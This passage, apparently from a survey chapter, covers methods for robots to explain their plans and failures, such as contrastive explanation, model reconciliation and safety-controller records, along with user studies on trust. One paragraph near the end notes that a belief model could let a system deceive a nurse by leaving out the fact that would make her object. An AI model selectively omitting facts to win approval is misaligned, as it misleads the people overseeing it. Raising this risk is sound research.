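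Krarup and colleagues' method turns the nurse's question into a constraint, "the plan must use the main corridor", and adds it to the planning model. The same planner computes a new plan, in which the robot waits for the porter and arrives after seven minutes. A validator checks this plan against the original model, and the nurse sees the original and new plans side by side. She can add further constraints. If she also rules out the porter, the planner finds no plan, and she learns that the robot cannot use the main corridor without help.

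On standard test problems with randomly generated questions, the second round of planning typically took less than four seconds longer than the first, although one question added almost two minutes.

However, a forced action may serve no purpose. The planner could satisfy the nurse's constraint by sending the robot a few metres into the main corridor and back, then along the side route. This plan would take only seconds longer than the original, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the main corridor is almost as fast as the side route. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints do not exclude such plans.

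### Finding what the person does not know

The comparison gives the nurse two travel times, but she may still wonder why the shorter corridor takes longer. Model reconciliation is a way to find the reason in the differences between her model and the robot's. Her model has the main corridor clear, with a travel time of two minutes. Suppose she also doesn't know that a lift is out of order and that a recess is full.

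The program searches for the smallest set of corrections to her model after which

cost of the robot's plan = lowest cost of any plan in her corrected model

Adding the trolley to her model is enough, because the model then also gives seven minutes for the main corridor and three for the side route. So the explanation mentions the trolley and leaves out the lift and the recess.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that if a robot explains a plan with as few facts as possible, a fact it reveals later can make that plan look wrong. They describe a kind of explanation that avoids this by revealing more at the start. The robot could also avoid explaining itself by following the plan the person expects, but that plan can have a higher cost. In their simulated search-and-rescue task, plans that needed no explanation had an average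 cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans, which took an average of 2.5 facts to explain.

Most versions of the method assume that the robot already knows what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that infers the relevant beliefs from the person's question. If the user asks why it cannot grasp the greenish cup, a language model searches the robot's records to check whether they include such an object, whether the robot has located the object in the room, and whether the robot meets the preconditions for grasping it. The explanation states the first mismatch found.

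The team tested individual steps on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The explanations were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to locate an object, but in only 79% of cases where a precondition was unmet. Some of these errors came from names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92%. These figures average ratings by one researcher and by the same language model that wrote the explanations, although the two agreed closely.

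The user can also correct the robot, for example by replying that the microwave is open, and the program then changes the robot's record. This is useful because neither side is likely to start with a complete model, as *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. But the user may be mistaken. If a nurse wrongly reports that the trolley has gone, the robot wastes a trip. If she wrongly reports that a wet floor is dry, it may drive too fast to stop. Designers could accept the user's correction when a mistake would only waste time and require a measurement when it could be dangerous, as the lunar rover's executor did.

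### Reading the answer from the active safety limits

A robot may also stop because of a safety limit, without any new decision by the planner. Suppose the trolley is missing from the map, so the robot enters the main corridor, detects the narrow gap and returns to the last recess. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, propose taking the explanation from a record that the safety controller keeps anyway. At each moment, it stores the state of the people, the robot and the surroundings, the action chosen and the limits that were active. A program uses this record to answer three types of question:

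| Question | What the program does | Answer for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you stop? | Looks up the limit that triggered the stop | The free width was 1.3 m and the minimum is 1.5 m |
| Why didn't you drive past? | Finds the limit that this action would break | A bed might not get through beside the robot |
| What if I move the trolley? | Changes the recorded state and checks every limit again | The free width would be 1.8 m, so the robot could continue |

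The last calculation changes the state but not the limits, so the nurse cannot persuade the robot to accept a narrower gap.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a steel beam across a building site. A forklift blocks its view, and its confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6. A worker offers to guide it past, and the robot agrees on condition that the worker stays within one metre. But in another example, the robot has to stop when a worker comes closer than 1.5 metres. Guided driving would therefore need its own distance limit, which the paper does not give.

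A monitor that predicts trouble can provide similar answers in advance. *Interpretable Run-Time Monitoring and Replanning for Safe Autonomous Systems Operations* (2020) describes a monitor for drones that gives the rule behind each "unsafe" prediction and lists the variables that, if changed, would reverse the prediction. The drone uses the same list to correct its course.

### When the plan was right for the wrong model

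Contrastive explanation and model reconciliation both assume that the robot's model is correct. Suppose that a porter moved the trolley an hour ago and the map is out of date. A contrastive explanation still compares seven minutes with three. Model reconciliation does worse, because it tries to replace the nurse's true belief that the corridor is clear with the robot's false one.

An assumption monitor can catch this error if it checks the map against new observations. If another robot has just driven through the main corridor, the explanation could be that the side route was the best plan for the map, but the map wrongly showed a trolley. The nurse learns that she was right, and the engineers know to examine how the map is updated rather than the planner.

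*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) makes the same distinction. An ordinary justification shows that a plan is the best one the robot's algorithms could produce, but not that those algorithms suit the situation. The paper's explanations fill in three sentence templates using the checks on assumptions described earlier. The first lists the violated assumptions, the second gives the estimated chance of success, and the third gives what that chance would have been if a particular assumption had held.

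They demonstrated this on a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. Early in one run, the explanation listed five violated assumptions and put the chance of success at about 0.05. The chance would have been 0.75 if the assumption "setup grippable" had held, presumably meaning that the arm could grip the blocks it had to place. A few steps later the assumption held, and the estimate rose to 0.75. However, the printed explanation for that point still lists "setup grippable" as violated, which contradicts the paper's text.

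The estimates come from a statistical model trained on 47 runs, so "would have been 0.75" means that runs with similar check results usually succeeded. It does not prove that fixing the grip would have the same effect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are also hard to understand for anyone who did not write the checks.

Coruhlu's diagnosis program also reports which actions failed because of a broken part, and when. The diagnosis may change later, so a technician who has acted on an earlier explanation needs to be told of any revision.

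### Helping people to find and fix a fault

Besch et al., Xu et al. and Cao et al. all demonstrated their methods without participants. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can help someone repair a problem. The study showed participants a simulated robot that failed to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They had to name the cause and choose a remedy, first without explanations and then, in most groups, with them.

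The analysis covered 70 people in five groups. One group never received an explanation, and the other four each received a different kind, which varied in whether it included the reason for the failure and the last successful step. When an object was hidden, the shortest explanation was "Robot could not find the object." The longest added that the robot had finished scanning and that the object was hidden from view.

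People were better at naming the cause of a failure when the explanation gave the reason than when it gave only the failed action or when they got no explanation. Explanations that gave the reason also helped people choose the remedy, compared with no explanation. The longest version worked best overall and was especially valuable for faults that the pictures didn't show, such as a software error.

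In a second experiment with 41 people, a trained network generated the explanations. Participants identified causes about as well with these as with explanations written by the researchers, and better than with none. They also did better at identifying remedies with the network's explanations than with none, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers chose the best of ten trained networks by its accuracy on the same 12 scenes they showed to participants, so the result is somewhat optimistic. On average, the ten networks' explanations and status messages were 82% accurate. If a robot wrongly reports that an object is too far away, its owner may move the object when the real problem is that something is blocking the robot's view of it.

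Every failure in these experiments had one known cause and one remedy. Das and colleagues left unknown errors for future work, although people would need the most help with those.

### Trust and judgement

Many studies measure trust instead. In *REX* (2024), an online study, participants trusted a robot more when it explained the cause of a conflict and the reason for its response than when it named only the type of conflict. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people generally considered a grasping or planning failure more severe if the robot seemed unaware of it or did not correct it.

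More explanation does not always produce more trust. Winikoff (2026) studied software that chooses actions from its beliefs, goals and preferences in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. A full explanation lists everything relevant to the choice, while a contrastive one gives only the reasons that separate the action from the alternative. If an office robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee, the full explanation has six reasons, but explaining why it didn't borrow a colleague's card takes only two, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

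Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

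Contrastive explanations also depend on guessing which alternative the person has in mind. In one scenario, the explanation compared turning a pancake with a spatula to tossing it. Participants preferred the full explanation, possibly because they had not thought of tossing the pancake and wanted to know whether it was ready to turn.

People can also find explanations more helpful without making better decisions. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with a planner that explained conflicts between activities. Half could question it in ordinary language through a language model, and half chose from fixed questions. The first group found the explanations more helpful, but its plans scored almost the same on average, 20.8 out of a possible 27 compared with 20.5 for the second group. This was not a robot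 task, but the same could easily happen with a robot's explanations.

Trust may also recover without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot at work and then chose whether to bet on its next attempt or on a coin toss. After a failure, a later success restored their willingness to bet on the robot. A study that measures trust before and after an explanation therefore needs a comparison group in which the robot starts working again without an explanation.

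An explanation can increase the number of correct judgements without making people better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose a robot makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, and people without explanations accept 70% of each kind. They judge 62 decisions correctly by accepting 56 right ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If a reassuring explanation raises acceptance to 90% for both kinds, they judge 74 correctly, but they also accept 18 wrong decisions instead of 14. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong decisions separately. Winikoff's study could not do this because the systems in it were trustworthy.

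Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play a game in which they looked at a map of a damaged building and decided whether a robot's route was the best one or merely a workable one. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation answered correctly, including on several maps where a partial explanation showed only that the route would work, so they did not take every explanation as proof that the route was the best. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations improved people's answers. Most participants also reported that their trust had grown, but the lack of a comparison group weakens that result too.

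### Whether the explanation gives the real cause

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that determined the robot's decision. Das and colleagues criticise earlier systems that learned to imitate explanations written by lay people. Their explanations sounded natural but did not show how the software had made its choice, so they could not distinguish between faults that look alike.

Xu and colleagues' method is more faithful because it uses the same data as the safety controller. But even a complete record may not establish the cause. The robot on the building site has data showing low visibility and a nearby forklift, but its confirmation that the forklift was responsible is an inference, since a dirty lens could have produced the same visibility reading. Krarup and colleagues' comparison is faithful in a more limited sense. It correctly shows what the planner would do under the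 new constraint, but the planner may never have considered that alternative when it made the original plan.

Engineers can test an explanation by removing the stated cause and running the decision again. If the robot still takes the side route after they delete the trolley from its map, the trolley was not the whole reason. The main corridor may also have been too dark. A nurse told only about the trolley would then move it for nothing, so the program should list every active limit that would keep the robot out of the corridor.

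Language models add another source of error, because they can misinterpret a user's question or misstate a planner's correct answer. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of their participants' questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure how accurately it summarised the planner's answers.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a model of what someone believes can be used to deceive that person as well as to explain a plan. A program that searches for the facts most likely to make a plan acceptable could leave out the one fact that would make the nurse object. Checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

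### How much detail each reader needs

The nurse, the engineer and the investigator need different amounts of information about the same event:

| Reader | Purpose | Suitable content |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Get the medicine delivered | A trolley is blocking the main corridor. The robot can pass if someone moves it. |
| Engineer | Find the part to fix | Measured width, minimum width, age and source of the map entry, and the monitor's identifier |
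| Investigator | Reconstruct what happened | Time-stamped sensor data, plans, active limits, software version and every message shown to staff |

The explanation for the nurse should be short, but it should include the reason for the failure as well as the failed action, as Das and colleagues' first experiment showed. An engineer needs enough detail to trace the alarm back through the safety case.

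Contrastive explanations may also be useful after an accident. Winikoff cites a study of driverless cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's understanding no more than ordinary answers to "why" questions, but did help them assign accountability for collisions and near misses. Investigators still need the underlying record, because every explanation leaves something out. In the Tempe crash, for example, a summary of the car's last decision would have omitted the repeated reclassifications before it.
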